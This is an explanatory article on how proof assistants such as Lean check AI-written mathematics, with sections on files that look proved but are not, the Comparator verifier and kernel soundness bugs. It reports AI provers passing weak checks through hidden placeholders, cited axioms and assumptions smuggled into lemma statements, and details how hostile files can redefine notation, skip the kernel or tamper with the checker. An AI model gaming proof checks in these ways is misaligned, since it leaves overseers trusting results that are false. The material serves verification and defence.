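# Machine-checked proofs of AI-written mathematics, and the risk of proving the wrong statement

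## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and why the author's ability does not matter

A proof assistant is software that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs as code and checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used examples. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing a pioneering system, Automath, around 1966. For decades afterwards, few mathematicians used such tools, because spelling out an argument in enough detail for a machine took far longer than writing it for colleagues.

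AI systems now write both the mathematics and the code. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, as The Indian Express reported, and withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. By OpenAI's count, 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42 percent, have a formal version in Lean, and people still need to read the others to check them.

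Bad writing used to help readers spot bad mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that people who were weak at mathematics usually wrote about it badly too, with the emphasis in the wrong places. "But AI has broken that signal," he adds. A language model writes with a professional's confidence whether or not its argument holds, and Tao thinks current systems are better at sounding right than at being right.

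The reader loses legibility here. A piece of work is legible if a reader weaker than its author can still tell whether it is right. De Bruijn's article *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* contains a legible claim, that 239 times 4649 equals 1,111,111. Finding the two factors takes some effort, but anyone with a pencil can multiply them, no matter who or what found them. Research mathematics is seldom this easy to check. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005), rank theorems by who can verify them. A layperson can follow the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a specialist, the classification of the finite simple groups (some 10,000 pages) takes a group of specialists, and the four colour theorem takes a computer. Everybody else relies on the people who did the checking. This worked tolerably when author and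 referee had roughly equal ability and a shared reputation to lose.

AI training adds a further difficulty. Developers train a model by scoring its output, and a reward exploit is a high score obtained without doing the intended task. If graders score proofs by reading them, an error that no grader notices gets the same score as a valid step. In the same article, Tao says of AI systems, "They will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal." He proposes forcing AI output into a formally verified language, which he thinks would in principle solve most of the problem.

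### Statements as types, proofs as objects

The machinery starts from ordinary statements of the form "x is a y", such as "London is a town" or "q is a rational number". De Bruijn writes these as "London : town" and "q : rational number", and calls the right-hand side a type and the left-hand side an inhabitant of that type. *The Type System*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, suggests a similar picture, in which a type is thought of as a set and a term (an expression in the language) as one of its elements.

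De Bruijn also treated proofs in the same way. A mathematical statement becomes a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs, so proving a statement means producing an object of its type. If the logic is consistent, the type of a false statement contains no objects. Logicians call this link between propositions and types, and between proofs and programs, the Curry–Howard correspondence.

His example is a theorem that for every real number x, if p(x) > 3 then q(x) < 5, where p and q are known functions. A proof of this theorem behaves like a function that takes a real number x and a proof that p(x) > 3, and returns a proof that q(x) < 5. To apply the theorem to the number a + b, the author supplies a + b and a proof that p(a + b) > 3. The program confirms that a + b has the type "real number" and that the supplied proof has the type "proof of p(a + b) > 3". It checks both with the same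 routine, which does not depend on what p and q are about. Checking whether a proof is valid therefore becomes checking whether an object has a given type, which a program can do.

### One theorem, from text to verdict

Take a very small theorem: if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. In Lean an author might write it like this.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
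  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q (`Prop` is Lean's type of propositions), and an assumption h, which is a proof of "p and q". The conclusion to be proved is "q and p". The remaining lines are tactics, commands that each build part of the proof automatically.

Lean's developers set out what happens next in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. The parser receives the characters of the file and returns a syntax tree, which records that `∧` stands between two expressions and where each command begins and ends. Macro expansion receives this tree and returns another in which more basic expressions have replaced the convenient notation, so that `p ∧ q` becomes `And p q`. (In practice Lean interleaves expansion with the stage that follows, layer by layer.)

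Elaboration does most of the work. It receives the syntax tree and returns terms in Lean's core language, a much smaller language with everything explicit. The statement becomes a type: for all propositions p and q, a function from `And p q` to `And q p`. Then the tactics run. The goal at the start is an object of type `And q p`. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two smaller goals, a proof of q and a proof of p. The line `exact h.right` fills the first with the right half of h, and `exact h.left` fills the second with the left half. Out of these pieces the elaborator assembles one object, here with some routine details left out:

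```lean
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The proof term is a function that takes h apart and puts the halves back together in the opposite order. Lean submits this term, not the script, as the proof.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that does the final check of whether a proof is valid. It receives the proof term and the type that the term should have, and works out the term's actual type from the inside outwards. By assumption, h has type `And p q`. Applying `And.right` to h gives a term of type q, and applying `And.left` gives a term of type p. `And.intro` combines these into a term of type `And q p`. The whole function therefore has the type that the theorem claims, and Lean adds `swap` to its environment, the store of accepted definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

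If the halves are swapped by mistake, the term reads `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. Its computed type is `And p q`, but the claimed type is `And q p`. Since p and q are arbitrary, the two do not match, and the theorem does not enter the environment. Normally the elaborator would report the mistake before the term reached the kernel, but the kernel does not rely on the elaborator. Every tactic must produce a term for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean's developers stress at the start of the Lean Language Reference. The kernel checks only the finished term, even if the tactic is a thousand lines of search heuristics and an AI model chose it by methods nobody can reconstruct.

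Some steps are calculations. The one-word proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves `1 + 1 = 2` because both sides evaluate to the same number. The tactic `decide` evaluates a statement to see whether it holds, so using it to try to prove `1 ≠ 1` produces an error message that the proposition is false. A last stage, compilation, turns definitions into executable programs and ordinarily does not affect whether a proof is accepted.

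Rocq divides the work in the same way. The Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the kernel as a type checker that verifies that terms have their expected types, and tactics as only a means of building the proof term step by step.

### Why the author drops out

The kernel checks a term against the type its author claims for it, using an environment of earlier definitions, theorems and axioms (statements accepted without proof). It receives no information about the author's name, record or intelligence, and it does not read the prose around the proof. A proof with a million steps takes longer to check than one with ten, but the kernel applies the same test to every step. A human referee is unlikely to be as consistent months into a long manuscript. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) says that machines are generally much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician.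 Machine proofs tend to include too much detail, while human proofs leave gaps.

A weak checker can check a strong author's proof because checking a proof is a different task from finding one. Provability in general is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every statement whether a proof of it exists. But an algorithm can decide whether a given formal object proves a given statement, and Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the basis of the whole technology. Lean falls slightly short of this ideal, because specially crafted input can make its type checker run forever. Its developers know of no case in ordinary use, and they say that logical soundness is unaffected. A checker that never finishes gives no verdict, so it does not accept a false theorem.

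De Bruijn compared an automatic theorem prover to a professor and a checker to a student. The professor's work is harder, but the student must follow whatever topics and methods the professor chooses. De Bruijn's main worry fits the present situation well. He was concerned about chains of argument too long for one person to grasp in a limited time, especially when they came from a group, "possibly of both people and machines".

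Human checking had already failed on some proofs that involved no AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole. Hales then turned to a machine check. By his account, relayed by The Indian Express, the formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised a known, simplified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. By the argument above, nobody has to read those lines for the proof to be checked.

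The fall in the effort needed to formalise a proof matters because asking every AI author for a formal proof is reasonable only if producing one is practical. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a full working week. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook compares this with OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow, which came with a Lean proof that took 17 hours. He assumes that a research page takes 20 times the effort of a textbook page, and calculates that formalising the paper by the old method would have taken 132,800 person-hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and hours on a large cluster of machines are not comparable with hours of human work, so his figure of "four orders of magnitude" for the reduction deserves little weight. Even with a much smaller factor, the old method would have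 taken years.

### Small checkers and sceptical readers

This moves trust from the author to the checker, and most programs have bugs. De Bruijn's reply was that a checker can be small. A proof may run to several megabytes, but a program that only confirms that each step follows one of a few logical rules can be short enough for a logician to inspect. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Someone who distrusts both the proof and the software that produced it can then write their own checker, and needs to trust only that checker and the logic.

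Barendregt and Wiedijk fit the rules of classical predicate logic, the logic of "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists", into one figure with 16 rules. Some systems have had many more. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) counted 108 in the original description of one system, Nuprl. He also reported J Moore's remark about NQTHM, a prover of the 1970s and 80s. For years, Moore said, anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than all of them together. Now, at 13 million lines, the proof is much longer than the program that checks it.

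Lean's kernel stays small by leaving work to the elaborator. The kernel does not search for proofs or perform unification, which means solving equations to fill in details an author left implicit. It also has no syntactic check that recursive functions terminate, because the elaborator must first rewrite them into a primitive form that is guaranteed to terminate. The parser, tactics and compiler are also outside the kernel. The official kernel is written in C++, and there are independent re-implementations in Rust and in Lean itself. One of these, nanoda, is a Rust program that rechecks proofs exported from Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page recommends it for cross-validation against the official kernel. A bad proof could pass both programs only if they had the same flaw.

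Robin Milner took another approach in the 1970s. His first system, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and complete proofs filled it up (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner therefore discarded the proof steps and kept only the theorems. He made "theorem" a protected data type, so a program can create a theorem only by applying the inference rules to axioms or earlier theorems. Isabelle follows this design. The design saves memory, but it leaves a sceptic with no certificate to check elsewhere, so the sceptic has to trust that particular kernel. De Bruijn's approach gives more assurance to a reader who does not know whether the author is honest.

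De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, retelling and reuse. A machine-checked proof cannot go through this process, they argued, so people must either believe it blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed that belief depends on a social process but rejected the conclusion, because many people can read the same short checker, write competing ones, and rerun the proof on different machines. Readers still rely on their own understanding, but of the checker rather than the proof.

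Pollack admitted that the substitution is not perfect. A checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a physical processor, so trusting its result rests partly on empirical knowledge of how hardware behaves. Trusting a pencil-and-paper proof does not depend on such knowledge in the same way. He thought it unlikely that a fault in the platform would cause a checker to accept a bad proof, and incredible that independent platforms would produce the same mistake. He worried more about a bug in the checking program itself, since it would be present on every machine that ran the program. De Bruijn also saw no way to guarantee correctness absolutely, though he judged computers better than people in every respect at mechanical verification. That comparison seems right, since the realistic alternative to a checker is a human referee who gets tired.

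### What the argument takes for granted

The author's ability is irrelevant only if three conditions hold. The file must contain a complete proof, with no extra axioms added to make the theorem easy to prove. The checker must be correct. The formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language together with every definition it uses, must match what its author or reader meant.

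An able author can do harm wherever one of these fails. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially "malicious", alongside code written to deceive, and prescribes stricter checks for them. The checker itself can also have flaws. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean's developers fixed it, and their recommended procedure for suspicious proofs was never exposed to it. A system that can help a conscientious researcher find such a flaw could presumably help someone else exploit one.

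Lean's developers separate the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". Pollack made the same distinction in 1997, using a purported proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as his example. A machine can answer his first question, "Is it a theorem?", by checking whether the file contains a derivation in the stated logic. His second question, "What theorem is it?", is about whether the formula at the end of the derivation is Fermat's Last Theorem. In Pollack's view, no machine can settle that, because one side of the comparison exists only as an informal idea in people's heads.

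The kernel does not check whether a theorem says what its author meant. Suppose the author had typed `p ∧ q` instead of `q ∧ p` as the conclusion of the small theorem above, and had adjusted the proof to fit. The kernel would correctly have accepted it, since "p and q" follows from "p and q". The theorem would still be named `swap`, because the kernel never checks a theorem's name against its statement.

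Once a trusted checker has accepted a proof, Pollack advises reading only the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The proof may use thousands of other lemmas and definitions, but if one of them were wrong in a way that mattered to the derivation, the checker would have rejected the proof. The reader also needs the software to display the statement, assumptions and definitions faithfully. People read a string of characters while the kernel works on a tree, and if the software prints the tree misleadingly, the reader can't rely on anything the checker reports.

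Pollack held that this remaining task is no harder than it is for an ordinary proof, where the reader also has to understand what the theorem claims. That is plausible for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, but it is less plausible in general. Paulson points out that a legible proof can expose a wrong definition, because the steps will not follow the reasoning that a knowledgeable reader expects. Someone who works through a proof on paper therefore also tests the definitions, even without meaning to. A reader who follows Pollack's advice and looks only at the statement loses that test, and an AI proof of millions of lines is too long for anyone to test this way. Paulson wants both a sound kernel and a proof that people can read. He worries less about pure mathematics, where most of the definitions already exist, than about real-world subjects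 such as computer security, where he has often seen dubious models chosen to favour the desired result.

Validity is also separate from understanding. Pollack observed that explanation has no bearing on whether a formal proof is correct. Barendregt and Wiedijk noticed that people can even finish a formal proof before they fully understand it, a feeling they compare to reaching for one more stair that isn't there. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is not worried by this, since there are already papers with 20 authors in which each author understands a part and nobody understands the whole. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, is more concerned. She told The Indian Express that a result contributes through the intuition it offers and the techniques it makes available to others, and a kernel's acceptance provides neither.

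## Files that look proved but are not

A kernel's acceptance of a file is evidence for a theorem only if the file contains a complete proof of it. Most Lean users judge this by the blue double check mark that appears beside a theorem in their editor when its proof is finished. The mark means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean's developers consider this enough for everyday work with libraries whose authors the user trusts.

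The same mark can appear beside a theorem that nobody has proved. An earlier lemma may be unfinished, or the author may have added an axiom. A step may rest on a calculation that the kernel never repeated, and some files contain code that changes how Lean reads them. The command `#print axioms` exposes most of these cases by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, including those inherited from other theorems.

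### Missing proofs

Lean users write `sorry` where a piece of a proof is missing. The file still compiles, with a warning, so that work on the rest can continue. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies an object of any type and can therefore "prove" any statement.

A `sorry` in the theorem itself is easy to notice, because a warning appears instead of the check marks. A `sorry` in an earlier lemma is harder to spot. If theorem A uses lemma B, and the proof of B is a `sorry`, A still gets its check marks because A follows from B. However, the axiom report for A includes `sorryAx`.

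People who test AI provers have often relied on a weaker check, that the file compiles and does not contain the word "sorry". In older versions of Lean, an incomplete proof could pass this check because of a bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. The tactic could sometimes fill a gap with a hidden placeholder and give no warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

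In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much the axiom report changes the count of solved problems. They ran the smaller version of the same prover on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and kept the proofs that compiled with no visible `sorry`. With 128 attempts per problem, the model appeared to solve 18. Running `#print axioms` on each proof showed that 8 depended on `sorryAx`, which left 10. When a tree search guided the attempts, the same check reduced the count from 44 to 25. It found no such proofs from two other provers, so a clean record for one model is poor evidence about another.

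The axiom report has itself been wrong. When Wieser (2025) proposed that Lean's re-checking tool forbid non-standard axioms, another Lean user, Thomas Zhu, pointed to an example in which the routine behind the report returned an empty list even though the proof contained a `sorry`.

A gap can also sit in a lemma's assumptions, where an axiom report will not show it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a theorem from quantum complexity theory. On April 29, 114 of the 283 results the team was tracking were still not fully formalised, although the only explicit `sorry` was in the main theorem. When an agent could not construct an object that the proof needed, it had sometimes added the object's existence to the lemma as an assumption. Such a lemma is valid and its axiom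 report is clean, because an assumption written into a statement is not an axiom, but anyone who uses the lemma still has to supply the missing object. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten before falling to zero on May 23.

### Axioms, standard and added

An axiom in Lean is a name with a type but no definition or proof. Anyone who declares an axiom of type "2 = 5" therefore has a proof that 2 = 5. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others.

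Ordinary mathematics in Lean nevertheless uses three axioms, which the developers describe as known to be consistent:

- `propext` (propositional extensionality) asserts that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` concerns the practice of treating related objects as one. On a clock face, 1 and 13 are the same hour. The axiom asserts that if a chosen relation holds between a and b, then the classes of a and b are equal.
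- `Classical.choice` takes the bare fact that a type has at least one element and returns an element, with no method for finding it. In Lean, the law that every proposition is either true or false depends on it.

Most working mathematicians use all three principles without comment, so a reader hopes to see an axiom report that lists no others.

An author acting in good faith can still add a bad axiom. The manual's example is a "free theorem" from the theory of programming languages, about functions that work on lists of any kind of element. Such a function may reverse or shorten a list, but it is supposed to treat all elements alike, so applying it and then relabelling the elements should give the same result as relabelling first. This is true in many programming languages and sounds harmless. In Lean, however, classical logic permits a function that empties any list of natural numbers and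 leaves other lists alone. If a list has one element of some other kind, and that element is relabelled as the number 42, the order matters. Relabelling first and then applying the function gives an empty list, while the other order gives a list containing 42. With the free theorem as an axiom, Lean can prove these two lists equal, and every statement follows from that contradiction.

A theorem that depends on an added axiom looks fine to an ordinary user, because the check marks appear and the build gives no warning. The axiom report shows the axiom's name, but the reader has to look up what it states. In the most blatant case, the axiom states the theorem itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that if a benchmark file already contains the desired conclusion as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it.

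A proof can add an axiom for a legitimate reason. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) can imagine a proof that takes one important earlier result as an axiom because formalising it would be too hard. The theorem is then conditional on that result, much as a paper is conditional on the papers it cites. He adds that every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust.

### Calculations the kernel does not repeat

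Some proofs need a large calculation. The tactic `decide` does this slowly, by the rules of Lean's logic. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. The manual uses `native_decide` to show that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500.

The speed requires trusting much more software. The kernel accepts the recorded answer without repeating the calculation, so a bug in the compiler can produce a false theorem. A library author can also attach a fast replacement to a definition, so that the compiled program runs the replacement while the kernel uses the original. No one has to prove that the two agree. *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) objects that users of `native_decide` trust "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". A reader who knows that a proof uses `native_decide` therefore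 still knows very little about what else to inspect.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which includes a screenshot of a very short file in which the theorem has blue check marks. The company had been trying out a code-review procedure with GPT-5.6 when it found a mismatch in one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a string. For a one-character piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary and compiled evaluation therefore gave contradictory results about whether the piece was empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

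The kernel correctly checked a valid deduction from a false axiom. `native_decide` had generated that axiom, and the axiom report listed it alongside the three standard ones. Anyone who ran that report and accepted only the standard three would have rejected the file. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the flaw. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the flaw was reported, and removed the remaining mismatch between the logic and the compiler within five days.

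The report entry that reveals such a proof has changed. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* in February that each compiled calculation would get its own axiom, whose name can be traced to the tactic that created it. Earlier versions of Lean showed general entries such as `Lean.trustCompiler`, and a reader who searches a newer report for that name will miss the problem. The new axioms let a reader inspect exactly which result the compiler supplied, but they also tempt people to permit every axiom whose name fits the pattern. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the guide to a proof-checking service, advises against this for untrusted code because an adversary can give a false axiom a matching name.

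Compiled calculations can still be correct, and Lean's developers regard limited uses inside vetted tactics as generally trustworthy. In 2025 the AI company Harmonic published International Mathematical Olympiad solutions that used `native_decide`. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine, but this meant relying on human review again. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which an AI prover may use `native_decide` while exploring but has to find a final proof without it.

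### Code that changes how the file is read

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, so a file can define new notation, tactics and programs that run while Lean compiles it. Mathematicians depend on these features to write formulas that look like mathematics. But the features also let earlier lines or an imported file change how Lean reads later lines, so a line's text alone does not determine its meaning.

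The author can, for instance, change what a symbol in the theorem stands for. A reader sees a familiar statement with an ordinary plus sign, but the file defines the sign as some other operation. The check marks and the clean axiom report are both accurate, because the kernel has checked a real proof of a different theorem. Rechecking the proof therefore does not help. A reader can detect the change by comparing the theorem that Lean stored with a statement the reader wrote separately.

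Other code leaves the statement unchanged but avoids the kernel's check of the proof. A program running during compilation can add a theorem to Lean's environment without sending it through the kernel, and a debugging option can turn the kernel's check off. In both cases the theorem may look like any other and show no suspicious axioms. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used a program that ran during compilation to "prove" a false statement, and the axiom report did not flag the proof. Other Lean users thought it impractical to block every such program. One of them, Sebastian Ullrich, suggested sending the compiled results through Lean again without rerunning the code that produced them, which the tool `lean4checker` does.

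A theorem can also fail to reach the environment. If code makes Lean crash at the right moment, the file may produce no error, and `lean4checker` finds nothing wrong because the theorem is not there to check. A checker can detect that the theorem is missing only by looking for it by name.

The most serious possibility is that a hostile file tampers with the computer used to check it. A tactic can do anything the user's own programs can do, including altering files, so someone who just compiles a hostile file may afterwards be running a modified checker or reading a modified statement.

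### From check marks to Comparator

Lean's developers arrange their recommended checks by how much the user trusts the author. They call a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest file may contain mistakes, even in its tactics, but no code whose only evident purpose is to get round the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Intent doesn't matter here, because users need the same protection against a prover that finds a loophole by accident as against a person who planned to use one.

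| Check | What the user does | What it newly catches | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check marks | Looks at the editor, or builds the file without errors or warnings | Gaps in this theorem's own proof; honest bugs in tactics | Library authors, including their choice of axioms |
| Axiom report | Runs `#print axioms` and accepts only the standard three | Placeholders in earlier lemmas, added axioms, compiled calculations | The honesty of library authors |
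| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that skipped the kernel; bugs in Lean's record-keeping | That no author is cunning enough to alter the statement's meaning, forge the stored files or attack the computer |
| Comparator | Submits the proof against a separately held statement | Altered statements; attacks during the build | The separate statement, the sandbox, Comparator itself, and Lean's logic and kernel |

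With all four checks, the user must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. `lean4checker` and Comparator also cannot verify compiled calculations because they have no access to the compiler, so a proof that must pass either check cannot rely on such calculations.

The Lean Language Reference treats every unreviewed AI proof as malicious, yet it recommends Comparator only for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. Many people who work with AI proofs use lighter checks. Axiom Math's service rejects placeholders, non-standard axioms and altered statements, but it assumes that the kernel has checked everything in Lean's environment. *AXLE* (2026), the paper on that service, calls this rarely an issue for typical AI-generated proofs and gives speed as the reason for the choice. That choice is sensible for a minor lemma but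 hard to justify for a claimed solution to a famous problem, since Comparator takes few resources to run.

### Comparator, step by step

Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Rute (2025) asked in *FRO's new verifier* how Comparator would work, and Böving replied that the user trusts the statement file completely but assumes that the solution file may be "arbitrarily evil". Comparator's other steps follow from that assumption.

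The user first writes the trusted file, named Challenge. It contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and any definitions the statement needs. For the theorem `swap` in the previous section, this would take a line or two. A settings file lists the theorem's name and the permitted axioms, normally the standard three. The other party supplies a file named Solution, which repeats the theorem and adds a proof.

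Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Code in the Solution can read files but can write only to system devices and the project's build folder, so it cannot rewrite the Challenge. Comparator also compiles and exports the Challenge before it processes the Solution.

Comparator next has a separate program open the compiled files inside the sandbox and export the definitions, theorems and proof terms as inert data. Comparator never opens these files itself because Lean loads them straight into memory and follows the addresses inside without checking them, so an attacker could use a forged file to attack any program that opened it. An attacker who takes over the export program can still only send data to Comparator, and cannot make it print "accepted".

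Comparator then checks that the named theorem has the same statement in both files, and that every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly, is also the same. It rejects a redefined plus sign even if the two files look identical on the screen. It also rejects a `swap` that concludes "p and q" instead of "q and p". The comparison is syntactic, so Comparator also rejects an honest author's file if it states the theorem in a different but equivalent way.

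The last two steps check the proof. Comparator looks through everything the proof depends on and rejects any axiom that is not on the list, which rules out placeholders, added axioms and compiled calculations. Then it replays the whole exported environment through Lean's kernel, including Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, so any theorem that skipped the kernel the first time is checked now. The user can also send the same data to nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, and a bad proof would then have to pass both.

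If all this succeeds, the Solution proves the statement in the Challenge, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. The *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the conditions for this guarantee. The user must control everything the Challenge imports, and must not have compiled the Solution on the same machine beforehand, because doing so could have altered the Challenge. The sandbox must also be secure. The page includes a workaround for a known sandbox weakness that a Linux update is due to fix.

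When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, Comparator can accept an answer that doesn't resolve the problem. Suppose a solver must fill in a proposition in the Challenge that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". The solver can fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this because the types match and the proof is valid. Its developers say that someone or something else must always check such answers.

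### What people run in practice

People were slow to adopt Comparator. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, posted in December 2025, Rute (2025) asked people publishing AI proofs whether they used it, and those who answered had not. Boris Alexeev, who had used AI to work on many of Paul Erdős's problems, checked his results by hand or with his own script, which he called easy to exploit. Thomas Zhu said that ByteDance's Seed-Prover team checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and non-standard axioms, and for final submissions also compared the statement with the original. The comparison wrongly rejected a few legitimate proofs, which the team then inspected by hand. By 2026, the maintainers of Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark for provers, ran both Comparator and nanoda on submissions and kept the statement files separate from the files solvers could edit.

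Speed is one obstacle to using Comparator during training. Böving reported that it took 20 seconds on a single processor core to check a proof of an Erdős problem, with Mathlib already downloaded. That is fast enough for a final verdict, but during training a developer may need to check proofs in large batches while expensive hardware sits idle, and Böving thought 20 seconds far too slow for this. He resisted adding a fast mode to the official tool because people would then no longer know what "it passed Comparator" meant.

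The rule against compiling the Solution first also puts people off, since anyone who develops a proof compiles it many times. Rute advised keeping the Challenge somewhere safe and running the final check on a fresh machine. He added that even a user who breaks the rule gets the best check available for Lean, because he thought an attack that rewrites the Challenge was beyond current AI. He gave that opinion in December 2025, and seven months later GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find the kernel flaw described in the previous section, so relying on his opinion now would be unwise.

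A harder problem is that many AI proofs come with no Challenge. The AI system has written the statement, the definitions and the proof together. Rute hoped for a tool that would automatically extract a short statement file from such a project. Böving called this an easy trap, because the file everyone is supposed to trust would then come from the untrusted source. Rute's alternative is for someone to write the theorem independently and then use the AI's version to prove it. Comparator can check that proof like any other, with the independent version as the Challenge.

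## Errors in the proof checker itself

Every check in the previous section relies on a kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Between July 22 and September 14, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. AI models helped find at least five.

### Why one contradiction is enough

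Such a bug endangers every statement, not only the false one that somebody proves with it, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both P and "not P" for some statement P, and let Q be any other statement, such as "2 = 5". Since P holds, "P or Q" holds as well. But "not P" rules out P, so Q must hold. The same argument works for any Q, so it would prove both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

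Lean has a proposition named `False`. As a type, it has no objects, so nobody can prove it if Lean is consistent. The kernel correctly accepts the following theorem about `False`.

```lean
theorem anything (Q : Prop) (h : False) : Q := h.elim
```

The theorem takes a proof h of `False` and returns a proof of any proposition Q. The term `h.elim` splits into one case for each way of building a proof of `False`, and since there are none, there is nothing left to prove. This is harmless unless someone can prove `False`. A soundness bug makes that possible, and the proofs that follow may contain no placeholder and have a clean axiom report.

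A flaw in the kernel is much less of a threat to theorems that people proved honestly. An ordinary proof doesn't rely on the flaw, and since the proof is a file, anyone can rerun it through the repaired kernel. A human referee's check can't be rerun this way. The danger is greatest for a new proof from an author the reader has no reason to trust.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

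On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of the independent checker nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had gone wrong in a postmortem. skybrian quoted long parts of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes.

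The flaw was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is nested if the new type appears inside some other type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel processes a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type. Some types have a "phantom" parameter, which none of the fields in their definition use. The auxiliary type omitted such parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments the author had supplied for them. An argument of the wrong type could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`.

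Nobody could have done this by accident in ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. The author had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped. Its own flaw was elsewhere, in the handling of projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structure. nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this flaw, and it was already fixed in the newest version a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's file exploited both flaws at once, so a user who ran both checkers, with a slightly old nanoda, would have got two acceptances of a false proof.

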